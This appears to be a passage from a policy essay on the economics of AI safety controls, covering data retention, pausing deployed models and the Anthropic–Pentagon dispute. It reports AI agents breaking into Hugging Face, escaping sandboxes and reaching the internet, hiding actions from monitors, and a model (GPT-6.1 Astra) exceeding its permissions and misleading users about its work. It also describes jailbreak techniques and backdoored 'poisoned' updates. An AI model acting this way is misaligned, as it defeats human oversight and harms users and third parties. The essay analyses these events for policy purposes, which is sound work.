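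Some of the fall may simply come with greater ability, since the earlier study found that larger models had more control over their written reasoning. It would be wrong to blame commercial pressure without more evidence. According to Fortune, several of the safety experts who objected to Astra's design worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model had reached its decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. He argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

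## Customers who do not want their usage recorded

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as it works can raise an alarm in time, but finding out what happened last week requires stored records. Many business customers don't let the developer keep any. Under a zero data retention contract, the developer doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs after the model has answered. Storing text is cheap, so the cost c of keeping records is mostly lost business from customers who refuse to be recorded.

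### What a developer learns only from records

Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

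Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each suspicious request from an account doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's. After k requests the odds are about 2ᵏ to 10,000. The probability is 0.02% after one request, 9% after ten, and 99% after twenty. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests never gets above 0.02%. This example overstates how well monitoring works, because an honest security engineer also sends many suspicious requests.

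Records also help people find the cause of an incident. Under zero retention, the developer doesn't keep the request it would need to reproduce a faulty run. Investigators could work out what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face largely because the agents' messages survived. If the agents had been working for a customer with zero retention, OpenAI would have depended on whatever records the customer had kept.

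### Why customers refuse, and what the contract leaves

Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 customers in banking, healthcare, law, government and other fields. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that a company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Many of these organisations also have rules about who may read privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and a developer's reviewers usually lack the clearance that the organisations' own staff have.

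Customers sometimes demand more than the law requires. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that organisations handling American health records don't need zero retention, because HIPAA allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That seems too strong, since the GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a lawful reason and keeps the data no longer than necessary. But a hospital that has promised its patients more than the law requires still has to keep that promise.

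Zero data retention also has exceptions. Blocking checks still run, and if Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. The contract also doesn't cover features that need storage. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer whose model uses Google Search can't stop Google from storing the resulting queries for up to three days.

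Agents with memory are the largest exception to zero retention. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with the stored state of its hosted agents. A customer who wants both a persistent agent and zero retention therefore has to store the agent's memory itself. The model's developer then has no records to review and cannot reset the agent's memory.

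### The terms in late 2026

As of November 2026, the terms below apply to businesses that connect their software to the models. The Google entries come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and the entries on Anthropic's newest models come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| | Standard storage | Exceptions for flagged content | Zero retention for the most capable models |
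|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse even under zero retention | Yes, for approved customers |
| Anthropic | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos; by default no conversation text for other models | Up to 2 years, even under zero retention | Fable: temporarily, for eligible customers. Mythos: only with Anthropic's express permission |
| Google | Only prompts that its classifiers flag | Up to 90 days, unless the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Google may log the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon for up to 30 days |

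OpenAI's zero-retention offer includes GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice. It may then store their text encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead store the text its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

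In August 2026 Google Cloud began requiring 30 days of complete logs for certain Claude models. By November it had extended this requirement to its own Argon and to OpenAI's newest models, though a model's developer can approve exemptions. Google keeps the Argon logs inside the customer's environment, and its staff don't read them if the customer has a Master Agreement.

Individuals get less privacy than banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic excludes its consumer plans too. If consumers allow training on their chats, Anthropic may keep those chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

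### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had gone furthest in restricting zero retention. From 9 June 2026 it required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let their text be stored for 30 days. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. It also applied when customers used the models through another company's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made Fable 5 unavailable to customers who hadn't agreed to data retention and sharing with Anthropic.

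In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but said the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Here a developer itself describes something close to the theory of competitive pressure.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention, and pointed out that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations. Willing reports that Microsoft had already restricted its employees' use of the Anthropic models. On 20 August, news of a change at Anthropic leaked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it said that a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let customers hold the records themselves. Until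 the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention.

OpenAI's announcement probably didn't prompt the new system, because Anthropic could hardly have designed it with over 100 customers in a few days. Customers' refusals are a better explanation, although a refusal matters more when a rival offers what the customer wants.

The temporary arrangement is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the new system. Before the replacement was ready, Anthropic gave up records that it had called essential a few weeks earlier, and in November it extended the arrangement to the newer Fable 5.2. It did limit the risk. Customers have to be eligible and generally may use zero retention only for their own internal applications, the blocking classifiers still run, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. But Anthropic says some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen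 from business customers, so a trustworthy customer's account can still be misused.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a developer's promise to delete records. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete.

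OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and that the publishers were only speculating about lost evidence. Some users tried to join the case to protect their conversations. One argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang refused to let him intervene. Sidney Stein, the presiding judge, upheld Wang's order in June.

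The order covered ChatGPT's consumer and Team plans and ordinary business use of OpenAI's models through other software. It didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. This was a strong reason for a law firm to pay for such a contract.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve conversations deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

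### The case against keeping records

The publishers wanted evidence about copyright, but the logs also held people's questions about illness, debt and divorce. Once a developer has stored records, people can use them for purposes that nobody mentioned when the developer collected them. Police might search them for a suspect, a government for its critics, or a spouse's lawyer for evidence of an affair. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that ChatGPT conversations suggesting a risk of physical harm to others can reach human reviewers and then the police. That may save lives, but the same process would work for any subject a government told the company to look for.

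Stored records can also be stolen. If a business has 10,000 exchanges a day with a model and the developer keeps each one for 30 days, a single break-in could expose 300,000 of them. A developer with thousands of such customers is a far more valuable target than any one of them. Almost all the stored exchanges are also innocent. If one in a million belongs to a serious attack, the developer keeps 999,999 others for each one it is looking for. Careful attackers may avoid being recorded at all by running an open-weights model on their own machines.

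By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained text. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. These safeguards make misuse by employees less likely, but they don't protect the text from a court order.

The people most exposed often had no say. A patient didn't choose the hospital's AI developer, just as the victim of a cyberattack didn't choose the attacker's. If b is the expected privacy harm per task to such outsiders, society gains from keeping records only when

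c + b ≤ p·H + r

where p·H is, as before, the expected harm that the control averts. For a hospital's requests to summarise patient notes, b may well be larger than p·H, and a customer who refuses retention is then protecting the public as well as itself. For a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, p·H could be much larger. A single retention period for every customer and model ignores this difference.

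### Detecting misuse without reading the text

The simplest compromise is to keep safety flags and delete the text. In the earlier example, the developer could store each account's running odds as a single number, which would reveal little to a thief. However, if the developer discovered a new kind of attack in June, it couldn't search May's requests for it. A person reviewing an account also couldn't tell from the number why the account looked suspicious, so they couldn't check whether the alarm was false.

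With customer-held records, the customer stores the text instead of the developer. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, searches for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the details and can share them to appeal. Anthropic's version also sends alerts to the customer. It is free, but customers who store the data in their own cloud account pay the cloud provider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at the bank Wells Fargo, who says he helped shape the system because his industry needs it.

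Both versions work best when the customer is the victim, for instance of a stolen password, because it then has a strong reason to investigate. They work less well when the customer is careless or is itself the attacker. The developer can still close the account in response to an alert, but without being able to read the evidence behind it. Attacks on several customers may also be harder to connect when each customer holds its own records.

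In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says that zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in August about how much original text a developer needs beyond the alerts. Anthropic's new system has since brought the two companies much closer together.

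Customers who distrust the developer also need some assurance that its software does only what the developer promises. Confidential computing is meant to provide this by running the software in a sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps the data encrypted in memory. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains, even a provider with full administrative access to the server can't see inside. Before sending any data, the customer's computer gets a signed fingerprint of the loaded program from the chip, a step called attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that outsiders have inspected, the customer releases the key that decrypts the data. Meta uses this method for AI features in WhatsApp.

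Attestation proves which program is running, but people still have to check that the program doesn't send out more than it should. Each update also changes the program's fingerprint, so a developer that needs to repair a monitor quickly must first get the new version inspected. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Incidents may be the hardest, because a design that keeps out curious employees also keeps out investigators trying to learn why an agent attacked someone.

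## Pausing a model that customers depend on

When investigators can't quickly find out why an agent did something harmful, the safest response may be to pause the model until they know. A developer that pauses a model before release loses little beyond some research time. If thousands of businesses already rely on the model, the developer loses revenue, may owe refunds, and gives its customers a reason to try a rival. Those customers also can't finish work that requires the model.

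### How the cost grows with use

Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue projected over a full year, was about $47 billion in May 2026, according to Dataconomy (2026). At that rate, stopping every model would have cost Anthropic roughly $129 million a day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of $90 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $183 million a day. A one-day stop would therefore have cost about twice as much in the third quarter as in the first half of the year.

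Pausing the models would save Anthropic little money, because many of its computing bills don't depend on use. It has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and expects to owe another supplier, SpaceXAI, about $102 million a day once all the promised capacity is available. Anthropic could use some of the idle machines for research, unless the fault that caused the pause prevented this.

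The company could survive a month without revenue, which would cost it about $5.5 billion at the third-quarter rate. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The larger danger is probably that customers would leave and not come back.

A short stop needs much less evidence than a long one. Suppose a stop would avert $10 billion of harm if the alarm is genuine. At a cost of $183 million a day, a one-day stop is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is genuine is above 1.8% (the cost divided by the harm), but a 19-day stop requires about 35%. An operator with weak evidence can justify stopping for a day to look for better evidence, but only if it can restart quickly when the alarm turns out to be false. The daily cost probably rises as the stop continues. Customers can postpone an hour's work and catch up later, but within a week many could move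 to another supplier.

Pausing a model may cost customers far more than they pay the developer. Suppose a company pays $5,000 a day for agents that process its invoices, and would need 100 temporary workers at $200 a day each to replace them. If it can find the workers, a pause saves the company $5,000 a day and costs it $20,000. The developer bears that loss only if it owes compensation or the customer leaves, so a developer that ignored its customers' losses might pause a model too readily.

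Contracts can shift some of the loss to the developer. If a developer promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for only 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A one-day pause would last more than thirty times that long, and the customer could claim whatever refund or credit the contract allows.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

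In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that a narrow weakness didn't justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company apologised to customers and said its other models would keep running.

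Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon, whose researchers had found the technique. In one case the technique had produced code that exploited a software flaw, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Government researchers tested the safeguards as they stood before and after Anthropic added its stricter classifier.

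Service returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as soon as possible. For the first week, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

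This pause did less commercial damage than pausing a leading model usually would. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and they could return to the older models they had used the week before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had included the model in most subscribers' plans at no extra cost until 22 June, so the suspension took up ten of the fourteen free days. Customers who paid by usage could switch to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token.

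A rough formula shows why these conditions matter. Let R be the developer's revenue per day from all its models, and u the share that comes from the model it stops. Let g be the share of that work which customers move to the developer's other models, and d the price of those models relative to the stopped one. The developer then loses

R·u·(1 − g·d)

per day. Take R as $129 million and d as one half, and suppose that a new model brings in 10% of revenue and that 90% of its work can move. The developer loses about $7 million a day, or $135 million over 19 days. Now suppose that the model has been on sale long enough to bring in 60% of revenue, and that customers rely on abilities the older models lack, so only 30% of the work can move. The loss is $66 million a day, or about $1.25 billion over the same period. The values of u and g are invented, but they show how the same 19 days could cost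 a developer nine times as much once customers had built on the model.

The suspension of Mythos disrupted customers' security work. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster says that companies had been using the model to find weaknesses and test their defences before attackers could make full use of similar models. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. McCann noted in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that European and Asian businesses had no recourse for the full 19 days, and Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries.

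Any lasting damage to Anthropic's sales seems to have been small. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. thezvi considers this slow for Anthropic but blames other causes, including the company's data-retention rule, several unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. However, rapid growth can hide lost customers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic also warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could damage its reputation with customers, whatever the outcome.

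### Four OpenAI cases

OpenAI has withdrawn a popular model, twice paused work on new ones, and abandoned a release. The cases differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company already depended on what it stopped.

| Case | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended | What paying customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Access to the model in ChatGPT | OpenAI restored it within days | A model they liked, though they had its successor |
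| August 2026 pause | Training of models meant for release, and some research | Training resumed after two weeks, other work more slowly | Probably no existing service |
| September 2026 pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days | Probably no existing service |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | An earlier upgrade |

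When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they preferred GPT-4o's manner, and some described the loss as losing a companion. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. The reversal shows that a newer and generally more capable model may be a poor substitute for one that people are attached to. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found a danger, but it would have faced the same protests if it had needed to withdraw the model for safety. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, when few users still chose it.

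The pauses of 2026 mostly affected work that customers never saw. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each research task to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the company's latest models intended for release.

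On 18 August a significant number of research tasks were still on hold, along with the largest training run of this kind that OpenAI had planned. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The company says its stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so part of the cost continues after the pause.

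In mid-August Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after its own agents took unauthorised actions, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). By then it had resumed most of the work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies had recent incidents to explain, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a rival without one would have done.

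OpenAI paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and reached the internet, but customers probably kept their service throughout. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so read literally, this could have included customers' agents. However, OpenAI later said it had restarted training and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also launched two models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the pause began, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026).

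OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its shutdown systems and barred internet access before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

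OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to sell. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes persisted too far, trying to use a tool or service without permission, and that it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI kept the option of using the underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

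Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and also sold a GPT-6.1 version of its cheaper Sol model.

Rivals overtook OpenAI during the wait. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra at launch. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, so OpenAI passed Google but still trailed Anthropic. OpenAI also cut Astra's main prices by 20%.

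OpenAI held back its strongest model while close rivals were improving theirs, which suggests that competition does not always defeat caution. The choice is consistent with the decision rule, because an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would harm paying customers, and OpenAI had good reason to expect that another incident would do it serious damage. Shelving a model also costs a developer much less than recalling it. Evidence strong enough to stop a release may be too weak to justify withdrawing the same model a year later, when customers depend on it, so developers have good reason to look hardest for faults before a release.

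### Making a stop affordable

Of the terms in the revenue formula, the developer has the most influence over g, the share of work that moves to its other models. It can raise g by keeping an older model running with enough spare capacity to take over, and by encouraging customers to test their products on both models. Anthropic already has some of the software for this, which sends requests to Opus 4.8 when Fable's classifiers block them. But if both models have the same weakness, or if the problem is in the servers they run on, the developer may have to stop both.

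Customers can also arrange their own fallback. After the June suspension, McCann quoted Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, who advised businesses to plan for a second model in their contracts. If that model comes from a rival, the customer loses less during a pause but can also leave more easily afterwards, which may make the original developer more reluctant to pause its model. A fallback from the same developer reduces losses for both the customer and the developer.

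The developer can also stop only part of the service. Anthropic had to withdraw its models from Americans in June because it couldn't separate American users from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. The same applies to safety faults. If a model misuses tools, the developer can disable the tools and leave ordinary chat running. If the fault appears only in long tasks, it can limit their length. But it must build and test these separate switches beforehand.

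A developer can also avoid a full stop by throttling the model, which means limiting how much customers can use it. Suppose agents cause one serious accident every ten days on average. If the developer cuts their use to a quarter, and accidents fall in proportion, there would be one every forty days, which gives investigators more time. Customers would probably drop their least valuable tasks first, so they would lose less than three-quarters of the benefit. But even a quarter of normal use may be too much if a single accident could be catastrophic.

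A developer could throttle in steps as its evidence grows, for example by closing the model to new customers, then limiting long agent tasks, and finally moving all requests to the fallback. A false alarm would then disrupt customers less, because the developer may resolve it before moving all requests. The developer could reverse the steps when restarting, so that a remaining fault affects fewer people.

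An agent is safer to stop halfway through a job if the software records each completed step, so that the agent can resume from there. Otherwise it may repeat a payment after the restart. One way to prevent this is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment system reject any number it has already processed. Some agents have reportedly kept working after a user typed a command to stop, which supports the Singapore guidance's advice to build the stopping mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop.

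A developer can find out whether all this works by rehearsing it. It could move 1% of its traffic to the fallback for an hour and see which products fail. Even if Anthropic lost all the revenue from that traffic, the rehearsal would cost it about $76,000 at its third-quarter revenue rate, less than one minute of a complete stop. Customers could run similar rehearsals with their own products. Without rehearsals, a developer may discover during an emergency that the fallback can't handle the load, or that nobody knows which customers' agents are doing something dangerous to interrupt.

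Contracts can remove some of the remaining cost. A developer could reserve the right to suspend a model when it has specified evidence of danger, and exclude those suspensions from its promise of continuous service. In return, it could promise prompt notice, access to a fallback and refunds for unused time. Refunds make each suspension more expensive for the developer, but customers may not accept the clause without them. Such terms are easiest to agree on when a model is new. A developer that has already promised continuous service would have to renegotiate with customers who have good reason to refuse.

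## Deployments the developer cannot switch off

A contract that lets a developer suspend a dangerous model is of little use if the developer can't reach the machines running it, as is normal on classified military networks. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even more control, because it can't know who has a copy.

### From hosted service to open weights

| Deployment | Who can stop the model | Who can see its use | Who can update it | Whether the developer can recall it |
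|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, within its contracts | The developer | Yes |
| Cloud partner's service | The developer, through the cloud provider, or the provider itself | The cloud provider, and the developer if the terms allow | The developer supplies a new version and the provider installs it | Yes, if the provider cooperates |
| Isolated installation | The customer or its contractor | The customer | The developer supplies a replacement and the customer decides whether to use it | Only if the customer complies |
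| Open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Anyone, for their own copy | No |

A developer can stop a cloud partner's service nearly as easily as its own. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds lost it too. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, they got it back soon after Anthropic's own customers did.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security agencies, is the best-documented isolated installation because a lawsuit brought out the details. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how it works. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and after that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov lacks the blocking checks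 of the commercial version and has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores.

To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before replacing the old one. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract term, which it has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic had therefore given up nearly all runtime control of Claude Gov before its dispute with the Pentagon began.

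Anthropic did keep control over training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on an isolated network, where nobody at the developer can correct a mistaken refusal. The customer has to wait for a replacement or find another model.

Open weights remove even this influence, because anyone with enough computing power can train a copy further until it stops refusing. A recall would require every holder to delete their copy. If 1,000 people have copies and each has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 0.004%, and a single remaining copy is enough to make more.

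### Why a buyer might fear the off-switch

For a customer, the developer's power to stop a model is also the power to stop the customer's work. Let v be the chance that the customer loses access in a given year, L the loss if it does, and A the extra value per year of the hosted model over one that nobody can withdraw. Ignoring other differences, the customer should choose the model that nobody can withdraw if

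v·L > A

Suppose losing access would cost a manufacturer $50 million, and the hosted model is worth $2 million a year more to it than an open one. If the manufacturer thinks there is a 1% chance of losing access each year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and it should stay with the hosted model. If a suspension persuades it that the chance is 5%, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million and it should switch. If it instead keeps an open model ready as a backup, and this cuts the cost of losing access to $10 million, the expected loss falls back to $500,000. The manufacturer can then keep using the hosted model as long as the backup costs less than $1.5 million a year.

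Customers also have to consider who can give the developer orders. The June suspension followed an order from the US government, so a company in Munich or Seoul could trust Anthropic completely and still worry about another such order. The Pentagon worried instead that a private company might interfere with a government's operations.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the district court, the Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a security risk at the time. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in place.

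In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't restrict what the law permits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which "would never hold any veto power" over it.

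Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, made a more specific objection. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to either restriction. This would have made Anthropic the approver, but it would have had no way to enforce the requirement because it couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with the model.

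Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to their military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

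According to the theory of competitive pressure, a developer will drop restrictions that mainly protect strangers when a large customer objects and can turn to rivals. Anthropic kept these two, even though it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its reputation for caution may matter a lot to other customers, or its leaders may have put their principles ahead of the money. Either way, the Pentagon could still buy models from other developers.

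### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

In a memo of 2 March supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told the district court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do so. The government did not explain how Anthropic could do this, or rebut the company's evidence that it couldn't. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed.

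The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration a week after the first, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and it told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

This risk is harder to rule out because testers can only sample a model's behaviour, and someone could train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 randomly chosen test prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers who guess what the trigger might be can do better, but they can't be sure of finding it.

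However, the same applies to a model from any other supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the court noted that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The argument is a much better reason to test every supplier's models carefully than to exclude one supplier, unless there is reason to think that supplier is more likely to commit sabotage. The government's reason was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, mainly because of how the company had negotiated and its public statements.

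### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law Hegseth had cited. That law concerns the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

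But Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that action separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in an opinion that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

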